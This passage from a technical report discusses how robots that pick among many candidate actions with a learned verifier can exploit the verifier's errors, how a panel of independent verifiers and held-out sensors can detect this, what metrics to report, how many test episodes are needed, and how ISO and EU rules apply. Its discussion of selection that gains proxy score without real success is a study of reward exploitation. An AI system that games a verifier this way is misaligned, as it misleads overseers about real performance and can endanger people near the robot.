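Researchers can also train a policy with the verifier and measure how much the policy improves. Wan and colleagues consider this improvement the quantity that matters, but researchers rarely measure it because each measurement needs a training run. The equivalent measurement for run-time selection takes much less work, since the engineer only has to attach the verifier and count the robot's successes.

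The third measure is how the verifier performs under optimisation, meaning a search for behaviour that scores well without succeeding. Wan and colleagues require this test for verifiers that supply a training reward or decide whether an action may go ahead. They consider average accuracy and calibration enough for ranking, a milder use, because the process that generates the candidates has no access to the score.

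That seems too lenient for best-of-N with many candidates, because picking the highest of 75 scores tends to select actions that the verifier has overrated. Errors that would average out over a large set of recordings still matter here, because a single large one can determine which action the robot takes.

Selection also undermines calibrated margins. Conformal prediction, a common way to set them, measures a verifier's errors on examples with known outcomes and derives a margin that should cover, say, 95% of later errors. This works only if the later examples come from the same distribution, and Wan and colleagues warn that filtering by the verifier's scores changes the distribution. Suppose all the candidates are equally good, their errors are independent, and the margin covers the overestimate for 95% of randomly drawn candidates. The top-scoring candidate's overestimate then exceeds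 the margin in 23% of decisions with five candidates and 98% with 75. Engineers who want such a margin should compute it from selected actions, using the same number of candidates per decision as the robot will use.

### A panel of other verifiers

Wan and colleagues propose measuring exploitability with a panel of verifiers that took no part in training the policy. At each stage of training, the panel scores the episodes that the training verifier approved, and they report the fraction it rejects. The panel should approve episodes from a policy that has really improved and reject those from one that has only learned to satisfy the training verifier.

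To test run-time selection, evaluators can increase N, the number of candidate actions, instead of comparing stages of training. The robot selects actions with one verifier, and the panel rescores the selected behaviour at each N. If the panel rejects more of that behaviour as N grows, this suggests that the robot is exploiting the verifier's errors. In experiments by Khattar and colleagues, an accurate simulator worked much like an ideal panel with one member.

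A panel can catch errors that only one verifier makes, but not errors that all its members share. Robometer and RoboReward-8B, for example, both confused the two drawers, so a panel that used either one to check the other would probably have approved the mistake. At least one member should use a different kind of evidence, such as a sensor on each drawer or a person watching.

### Nine metrics

Wan and colleagues also list nine metrics that researchers should report for a verifier. They recommend the first six in the table for scores used for selection and the last three for scores used for optimisation. The right-hand column applies each metric to a robot that selects its actions.

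| Metric | What to report | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rollout count | The number of episodes behind every success rate | A trend that rests on a handful of episodes |
| Error rate by type | False approvals and false rejections separately, with the number of labels | A verifier that is usually right but mostly errs by approving bad actions |
| Rollout type | Whether the recordings come from teleoperation, a script or the policy itself | Accuracy on demonstrations that doesn't carry over to the policy's samples |
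| Agreement with human labels | The agreement rate, the number of labels, and how often two people agree | Labels too inconsistent to check a verifier against |
| Calibration | The score minus the actual success rate, for each range of scores | A score of 0.9 for actions that succeed half the time |
| Cross-embodiment transfer | The error on an unfamiliar robot minus the error on those used in training | A verifier that fails with a new arm or gripper |
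| Proxy gain that transfers | The panel's gain divided by the verifier's gain, with both gains | Rising scores without better behaviour |
| Verifier error over training | The error on episodes from the first and last versions of the policy | A verifier that becomes less reliable as N grows, if N replaces training stages |
| False positives under search | Bad behaviour found by searching for high scores | Rare, overrated actions that appear only among many candidates |

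The proxy gain that transfers is the panel's gain divided by the verifier's. It is 1 if the panel shows the whole improvement and 0 if it shows none. On the frying pan task of Khattar and colleagues, the predicted reward rose by 0.077 as the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, while the clean reward fell by 0.005. With the accurate simulator as the panel, the ratio is about −0.06. It is also about −0.06 on the easiest obstacle tasks, again with position noise. Wan and colleagues warn that the ratio becomes unstable when the verifier's gain is small, as it was on the obstacle tasks. A ratio near zero doesn't prove harm, because equally good candidates would produce the same result, so it has to be reported with the outcomes.

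In September 2026, Wan and colleagues noted that robotics researchers had not yet run the searches on a learned verifier that the last three metrics require. Over the next two months, Luo and colleagues, and Bakshi and Bose, published experiments that provide some of the missing evidence. A shared benchmark that measures different verifiers on the same candidates would make the results easier to compare.

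### A test across values of N

Suppose a manufacturer plans to sell a robot that chooses among 30 candidate actions. The engineer keeps everything constant except N, the number of candidates, and runs the robot with N set to 1, 5, 30 and 75. The run at N = 1 shows how the policy performs without selection. The run at N = 75 shows whether performance declines just beyond the planned setting, as it seems to have done in the best-supported reversal that Khattar and colleagues report. If the sampler adds noise to the policy's usual draws, the test also needs a run in which the robot chooses among the candidates at random.

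Each value of N should be tested with the same objects, starting positions and instructions. A simulator can reset the scene exactly. On a real robot, the engineer can mark the positions on the table and test the values of N in shuffled order, so that changes in the light or wear on the gripper don't affect one value more than another. The person who judges the outcomes shouldn't know which N the robot used.

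The engineer has to measure outcomes with something other than the verifier. In simulation, the engineer can use the true positions of the objects and a record of every contact. On a real arm, the options include a force sensor, a drawer sensor or a person who doesn't see the verifier's scores. If the verifier is a simulator, the engineer needs a more accurate simulator or a real robot, because testing in the same simulator would repeat the verifier's mistakes.

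The software should save every candidate with its score, its predicted violations and the robot's state at that moment. An episode with 40 decisions and 75 candidates per decision produces 3,000 action chunks. If each chunk has ten commands of seven numbers, the chunks contain 210,000 numbers and take up less than a megabyte. With this log, an engineer can repeat the selection using only the first 5 or 30 candidates and can ask a panel to score the rejected ones. Khattar and colleagues repeated the selection with fewer candidates for position noise, but not for the two errors in the arm's response, because for those errors they had checked only the selected actions in the accurate simulator.

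The log can't replace separate runs at each N, because it covers only the states that the robot reached with 75 candidates. With five candidates, the robot might have reached different states.

The engineer should report violations and task completion separately, because a completion rate alone would have hidden the doubling of violations on Khattar and colleagues' banana task. Wan and colleagues report that, across benchmarks with separate safety checks, policies that complete more tasks are not safer. The engineer should also count wrong-object failures, which would provide the labels for the check that Luo and colleagues run before training.

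### How many episodes are needed

Take the rise in violations from 10% to 18% on the hardest human-safety tasks of Khattar and colleagues. The number of episodes needed at each N to detect a change from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂ is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 0.10 to 0.18, n is about 290 episodes per setting, or 580 in total. A 90% chance of detection requires about 390 per setting.

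Khattar and colleagues first ran 50 episodes at each setting, enough to detect such a change only about one time in five. Their extension to 90 episodes at each setting raised this to about one time in three. Finding "no significant increase" in 50 episodes is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Using identical scenes somewhat reduces the number of episodes needed. If half of the scenes with a violation at the lower N also have one at the higher N, about 215 pairs of episodes are enough. At two minutes per episode, including scene reset, that takes about 14 hours on a real robot. The episodes should cover many scenes, because repeated episodes on the same few tasks mostly show how the robot behaves on those tasks. The engineer should also choose the main comparison in advance, because four values of N allow six comparisons and one of them may show a change by chance.

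Detecting an increase in rarer violations takes far more episodes, about 2,300 at each N for a rise from 1% to 2%. If a robot completes 300 episodes without a violation, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. For severe but rare accidents, using saved candidates and simulation is more practical than running enough episodes on a real arm, although their results are only as reliable as the simulator.

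### What standards and law cover

The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part on the robot and another on its integration into a workplace. The first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has headings for speed monitoring, protective stops, software-based limits on motion, and power and force limiting. Functions like these can restrain an arm whatever program commands it, so they could soften a collision caused by a bad choice of action, but they would not prevent a wrong action that stays within the limits, such as gently opening the wrong drawer.

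Other headings cover the parameters of safety functions and changing or adding component parts, but none mentions machine learning or choosing among candidate actions. The scope statement in ISO's *Robotics* (2025) also excludes consumer products and service robots that work where the public has access, so a household robot would need other rules.

In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) covers changes to software, because its definition of a "substantial modification" includes both physical and digital changes. Such a modification is a change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective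 devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Raising N from 5 to 75 is a digital change, but under this wording it would often not count as a substantial modification. For example, if the manufacturer had planned for N to be adjustable, the definition would not apply even if violations increased. The Regulation also excludes machinery built for research and temporary use in laboratories, and this exclusion probably covers many of the arms used in the experiments.

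The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires third-party assessment of safety components, and machinery with embedded systems, that use machine learning to ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A fixed policy with a fixed verifier doesn't learn while it works, so in ordinary language it isn't self-evolving. However, the certification company Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of the term, and says the term covers much more than many technologists might assume.

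The selector would also have to ensure a safety function, which the Regulation defines as one that serves a protective measure against a risk. A verifier that scores only progress on the task seems not to meet this definition, but one that penalises predicted contact with a hand might. If it did, the logging rule could apply. According to CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a trade association's summary, manufacturers must store data each time safety-function software makes a decision. The summary does not specify whether the data must include rejected candidates.

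The EU's AI Act now applies to machinery mostly indirectly. Under a July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect, among other things, risk management, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents (Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, 2026).

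The amendment also changes the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The new definition covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure endangers them. According to an explanatory recital, AI intended solely for performance optimisation or automation does not fulfil a safety function. A verifier meant only to speed up a task seems to fit that description, but the second half of the definition might still cover it, because a fault in the verifier could steer the arm into someone's hand.

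None of these headings, definitions or amendments mentions a run-time selector, the number of candidates (N) or a sampling temperature. A manufacturer could still treat all three as part of the certified product and repeat the test across values of N whenever one of them changes.
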